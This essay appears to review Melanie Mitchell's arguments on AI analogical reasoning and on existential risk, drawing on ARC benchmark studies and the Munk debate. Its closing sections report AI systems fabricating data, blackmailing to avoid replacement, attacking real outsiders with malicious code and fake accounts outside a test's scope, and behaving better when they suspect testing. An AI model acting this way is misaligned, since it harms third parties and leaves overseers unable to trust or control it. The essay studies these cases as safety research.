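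On the original digit matrices, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48% while people scored 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, so it had not simply misread the puzzle. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed GPT-4's scores or people's, which counts against the idea that any unfamiliar change would lower the model's score.

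None of the models was a reasoning model, and the prompts called for an immediate answer, so the models could not write out any steps. People could stop and work out what came after t.

### Counting or analogy

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to an earlier version of the study. They argued that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position, and that language models fail because they are bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run computer code, it matched people on such puzzles, mostly by using code to look up the positions without being told to.

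Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter comes after b in a shuffled alphabet, not that b is the sixth letter. They also objected that arithmetic went against the spirit of Hofstadter's puzzles, and pointed out that the code helped less with sorting or repairing a string.

They make the stronger argument about counting. In their own checks, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even in altered alphabets, so it had the information it needed for the simplest puzzles. But Webb's experiment still matters, because looking up positions only helps a system that has found the rule. GPT-4 often seems to have found the rule but failed to apply it. Mitchell's own distinction between competence and performance suggests that it deserves some credit for finding the rule.

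Testing better models could settle the matter, but researchers do not seem to have published a letter-string test of the leading reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which tested two small open models on the ordinary alphabet. After two solved examples, both could usually replace a last letter with its successor, but they were worse at replacing a first letter with its predecessor. These results are only weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

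### ARC and ConceptARC

Most of the testing has moved to grid puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on ideas that people seem to have from infancy, such as objects, number and simple geometry. Researchers now call the first version ARC-AGI-1.

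Mitchell thought many ARC puzzles were too hard even for people, and that this could hold back research. In 2023 she, Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Vikram Odouard published ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept appears in many forms, so a solver who has grasped it should do well on all of them. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people scored 91%, the best program from an earlier ARC competition 52%, and GPT-4 25%.

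That gap soon closed. In December 2024, Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. It scored 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. The best entry in that year's competition had scored about 54%. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could do this, called it "a genuine breakthrough".

### Right answers and intended rules

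Mitchell's team responded by investigating how such models got their answers. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave ConceptARC to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. They judged whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designers intended.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Models usually receive the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and return the second smallest of them. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only by treating colour codes as quantities.

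The table gives results for models that could also run code. The figures for intended rules cover all the puzzles, including those the models got wrong. For text, they combine the study's separate figures for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Text: right answer | Text: intended rule | Images: right answer | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
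| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

People, who saw only images, got 73% right on their first attempt. When the models worked in text, about 27% of o3's and Gemini's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19% of Claude's. The figure for people was about 7%. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Beger and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone can overstate models' capacity for humanlike abstraction in text and understate it with images.

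The comparison with people has weaknesses. The researchers did not give people the grids as digits, which might have led them to take the same shortcuts, and could not classify 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. A model's stated rule might also differ from the one it used, although rule and grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

A smaller experiment in the same study avoids these problems. The team replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "?" for 1, without otherwise changing the puzzles. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team called the experiment preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence that a recent reasoning model still depended on the familiar format.

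### ARC scores at the end of 2026

AI systems have since come close to the top score on every version of ARC. On the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, three leading commercial models from early 2026 scored 84% to 89%, mostly at low-effort settings. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The system that scored 91.25% was specialised, not a general chatbot.

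ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small interactive worlds whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that it reached 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves its earlier reasoning. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with this kind of setup.

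Constantin's headline goes too far, because the harness only let the model reuse its own work, much as people remember what they just figured out. But the gap shows that a score measures a model and its harness together.

### Mitchell's newer tests

Mitchell still doesn't regard even the first ARC as solved. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, argue that someone who has learned a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to use each rule in five ways:

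- write a program that carries it out
- say which new examples follow it
- invent an example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave answers that did not follow it.

These low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because passing five tests in a row is harder than passing one. The team checked this on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. Five different tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, and the same test repeated five times did so 20.2% of the time. Most of those failures therefore came from repeated testing rather than from differences between the tests. The study also has no human score on the five tests, since team members had only checked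 that someone could fill in the grid for each new puzzle.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found both inconsistency and signs of real abstraction. The team, which included two of Mitchell's collaborators, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Yet the model's internal representations of puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were similar even when the puzzles looked quite different. The team have not shown that the model uses these similarities to find its answers, and they tested only openly available models, which trail the best commercial ones.

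### Whether the 2020 intuition failed

It failed as a forecast about solving analogy puzzles. Further training was enough to make GPT-3 itself good at zero-shot letter-string puzzles, and reasoning models then solved the grid puzzles. The leading models still begin by learning to predict text, as GPT-3 did, and it would be a stretch to call their later training "something quite different."

Mitchell's best defence comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and fellow skeptic who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated because the model wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 worlds while solving them. That is closer to Copycat than anything GPT-3 did, but Astra came up with its descriptions during the task, whereas Mitchell had to build Copycat's concepts in.

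However, her intuition was about robust, humanlike analogy, and it isn't settled whether AI's analogies are robust or humanlike. GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols is evidence against robustness, but that model is older, and nobody seems to have published the same test on GPT-6 Astra. Marcus also calls robustness the key unknown.

### Whether humanlike rules are a fair demand

Mitchell made this demand before the models improved. She used the word "humanlike" in 2020, and Chollet designed ARC to measure a humanlike form of intelligence. Anyone who cites an ARC score as proof that a model reasons as people do should expect someone to check the reasoning. Her evidence did change. In 2023 low accuracy was enough to show a gap between people and machines, and she turned to the rules once accuracy no longer showed one.

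The demand is much less fair as a test of whether AI can make analogies at all. A few examples nearly always fit more than one rule, and the rule the designers intended is not the only valid one. Beger and colleagues accept this and don't call the unintended rules incorrect. They add that reasoning unlike a human's can be an advantage in science, where it may find patterns that people miss.

A fairer test is whether a rule keeps working when the puzzle changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Claude's second-smallest-digit rule would break if someone renumbered the colours, and a tester could show that without deciding what counts as humanlike.

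## Superintelligence and existential risk

In the 2018 essay, Mitchell wrote that the most dangerous thing about AI was that people would trust the systems too much and "give them too much autonomy" without fully knowing their limits. Solving a grid puzzle by the wrong rule does no damage, but the same kind of mistake matters when AI acts without supervision. She imagined an airport security system that mistook a passenger's face for a criminal's, and a driverless car that missed a pedestrian in unusual light. She also quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

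People can hand too much control to a weak AI system or a strong one, so the warning holds regardless of one's views on superintelligence. Ranking this danger above superintelligence requires a further argument, which Mitchell made a year later.

### The argument against Russell

Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, answered the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* warned that people might build superintelligent machines with the wrong objectives. Russell imagined a climate-control system with the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, which concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Mitchell thought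 a machine like that could not make a mistake like Russell's. Her argument, first published in The New York Times, goes like this:

1. Human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and nobody can easily separate its emotions, desires and sense of self from the rest.
2. A machine with general intelligence would be integrated too. Its goals would develop along with its other qualities as it took part in human society, so engineers could not simply insert them.
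3. General intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and these would restrain how the machine pursued its goals.
4. So no machine could be intelligent enough to defeat humanity and still wipe it out over a badly worded instruction.

She also doubted that a machine could have human flexibility while keeping a computer's speed and precision. Hofstadter had suggested in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a thinking computer might not add quickly, because the thinking part of a mind has no access to the rapid calculations underneath it. Mitchell suspected that emotions and "irrational" biases are also part of what makes people generally intelligent, though she wrote, "I can't prove it." LLMs have made Hofstadter look half right, since they have trouble counting but can largely make up for it by writing and running code.

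The first premise describes people, and the second assumes that machines will resemble them. Even if both are true, they are not reassuring, because a machine with its own desires and sense of autonomy, whose goals no engineer can set, is close to what Russell feared.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which treats knowing what people value and caring about it as a single ability. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separated the two in *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023). He contrasted common sense about what is, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, with common sense about what ought to be, such as that it's bad to murder a friend and take his things. An intelligent sociopath knows both facts but isn't moved by the second. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this point to say that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

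Russell's example mixes up two dangers. One is that the climate system misunderstands its instructions. Mitchell has a good answer to this, and LLMs have strengthened it, because a current chatbot can recognize that someone who asks for less carbon dioxide doesn't want everyone dead. The other danger is that the system understands what people want but disregards it, and only the third premise would rule that out.

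Mitchell sometimes defended that premise by definition. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a podcast debate in which she told Russell that a machine that failed to grasp what people really meant would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it would not make the machine any less dangerous. Her later idea of jagged intelligence makes the premise even harder to defend, since a jagged machine could be excellent at planning and bad at judgement.

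According to the orthogonality thesis, a capable machine with terrible goals is possible. The thesis refutes Mitchell's claim that such a machine couldn't exist, but it doesn't establish Russell's claim that people should plan for one, because it doesn't cover how likely engineers are to build one.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 Mitchell defended her view at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Mitchell and LeCun argued against it, for reasons that partly conflicted. LeCun thought human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away, though not through LLMs, and that people would keep it under control. Mitchell thought nothing that powerful was coming in the foreseeable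 future.

Karl von Wendt, who supported the motion and called himself heavily biased, summarised her case in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). She argued that AI has no will of its own, that a superintelligent machine would understand what people wanted, and that AI would not make existing threats from malicious people much worse. She also called fears of extinction ungrounded speculation that distracted from present harms, such as misinformation and bias.

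Russell's well-known reply to the point about will was that a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. It needs only a goal and enough understanding to see what would stop it from reaching that goal, not a survival instinct or a wish for power.

Byrnes also responded to Mitchell on timing. He noted that the motion set no date, and argued that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers found it was due to hit the Earth in 2123. He agreed with her that LLMs were a dead end, but thought nobody should be 99% sure that the whole field was more than 30 years from building anything that dangerous. He pointed out that other researchers were already working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and the other things she considered missing.

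Byrnes also objected to Mitchell's demand for evidence, which he took to mean mathematical models already validated against data. He imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien ships approach the Earth. Nobody would have a validated model of alien invasions, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. The comparison is fair about standards of proof, but it assumes that powerful AI is approaching, which the two sides disagreed about in 2023. That assumption is harder to deny now that AI is proving long-standing mathematical conjectures.

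Mitchell's weakest argument was that talk of existential risk distracts from other serious problems. Byrnes pointed out that this assumes the motion is false. If AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, which was roughly his own view, the risk would deserve attention even if it did distract from those problems. The argument might still be a good one about how newspapers should divide their coverage.

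Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and the result was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for Mitchell's side. The number of people who voted the second time is not public, and a shift this small may be noise. The clearer result is that nearly two-thirds still supported the motion, although 92% had said beforehand that they might change their minds.

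### Arguing about expert opinion

Mitchell was suspicious of the community most worried about existential risk. In a December 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, quoted in Mind Matters (2022), she wrote that to many outsiders AI alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) "looks something like a religion". The comparison may fit some people in that community, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

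Her complaint about a widely repeated statistic was better. In 2023 prominent people were claiming that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, and Mitchell published a fact-check. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin criticised Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris for spreading the claim, and pointed readers to Mitchell's post. The number came from a 2022 survey that 738 researchers answered, about 17% of those invited. Only 162 of them answered the question behind the 10% figure, so half was about 80 people. That question asked about people losing control of advanced AI, and it counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction.

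The low response rate would matter most if worried researchers were more likely to reply, and nobody has shown that they were. A later round of the survey had a similar result, with between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said she had ignored her own invitation and speculated that the people who answer tend to be junior or keen to be heard. So "half of AI researchers" was an overstatement, but many researchers do hold the view. Their guesses are also weak evidence about the risk, because no one has a track record in forecasting extinction.

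Hofstadter's change of mind is awkward for Mitchell in a different way. He had feared AI for years but had thought that machines able to rival people were very distant. In interviews in mid-2023, he said that LLMs had shaken some of his core beliefs and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. Mitchell had based her 2019 essay partly on his account of the mind. Hofstadter kept much of that account and still concluded that machines that could rival people were arriving. His alarm shows that someone can accept most of Mitchell's picture of human thought and still fear AI, though it is not an argument for that fear.

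### Chatbots that lie and threaten

By 2025 the discussion had moved from imagined machines to real ones. In her July 2025 Science column *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Mitchell described a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website and got neatly formatted results that Claude had made up. Tests by AI companies had produced stranger behaviour. In one, Claude was working for a fictional firm and threatened to expose an employee's affair to avoid being replaced.

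Mitchell attributed such behaviour to two stages of chatbot training, neither of which requires the model to want anything. A model trained to continue human text can imitate any character in it, including a cornered machine from science fiction. Further training then rewards answers that people like, which favours confidently making something up over admitting failure.

In September 2025 Mitchell published *Magical Thinking on AI*, a reply to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. He had described AI as something like a new species with goals of its own, which the United States and China would have to control together. She thought he was attributing mysterious powers to systems whose behaviour had ordinary explanations. In March 2026 she similarly criticised people who call AI systems devious and scheming, words that imply intentions no one has demonstrated.

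Her account fits the blackmail test well, since the test's scripted scenario made blackmail the obvious next step. It's less useful for predicting what a model will do with real tools, and an AI agent playing a thief can still move real money.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, soon had a case in which no one had given the model a role to play. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with an open internet connection and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts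 to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

This is close to what Mitchell warned about in 2018. Experts gave a system a lot of freedom and discovered what it was doing only after their security team noticed unusual data transfers. UK AISI has since tightened its isolation and monitoring, and says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. Domingos's line about stupidity fits less well, because Mythos 5 was good at the attack, even though it misjudged whom it was allowed to attack.

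During the run, the model had described its targets as simulated personas, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether role-play explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 added, it continued the attack every time. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

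If the model had only been confused about what was real, it should have stopped as the evidence mounted. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's bad arguments all supported the same conclusion. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument for the opposite conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks caused it, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

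This also counts against the third premise of Mitchell's 2019 argument. Mythos 5 had enough social knowledge to recognise the harm when asked, but this did not stop it when it had a task to finish. Mitchell could reply that a system this inconsistent lacks the integrated intelligence she was writing about, but then her argument gives no reason to think the systems companies actually build are safe.

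She has a stronger case on the word "scheming". Nothing in the investigation points to a secret long-term plan. After reviewing separate incidents, Anthropic described the problems as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Those terms fit the evidence better than "scheming" does. "Deceptive" is still fair for the fake accounts, since they were there to mislead someone, whatever was happening inside the model.

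Mythos 5 was also not the only model to behave this way. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate rose across OpenAI's successive models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's later models did it in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and may have been role-playing.

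### Low risk, and the reasons for it

None of this amounts to a threat to human existence, and independent reviewers have agreed that the models of mid-2026 posed little risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk from misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

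The verdict gives Mitchell some support, but its reasoning differs from hers. She had argued in 2019 that a more intelligent machine would be safer because good judgement comes with intelligence. METR's researchers found the models fairly safe because they were limited, and that kind of safety shrinks as the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review, again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

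Humanity's survival so far does little to settle the dispute. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%. If someone had estimated 10% at the time of the Munk Debate and spread the risk evenly over ten years, they would have given humanity about a 96% chance of reaching December 2026, compared with 100% if there were no risk. Nobody would have been around to record the opposite result, and survival is even weaker evidence against people who expect the danger only from later, stronger systems.

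The incidents don't prove the other side right either, because an agent that acts recklessly in a badly isolated test is still far from able to defeat every human effort to stop it. Better evidence would come from finding out whether more capable models stay within their limits when they don't suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's researchers could not establish this for Anthropic's newest models, because the models that behaved best were also the most likely to suspect a test.
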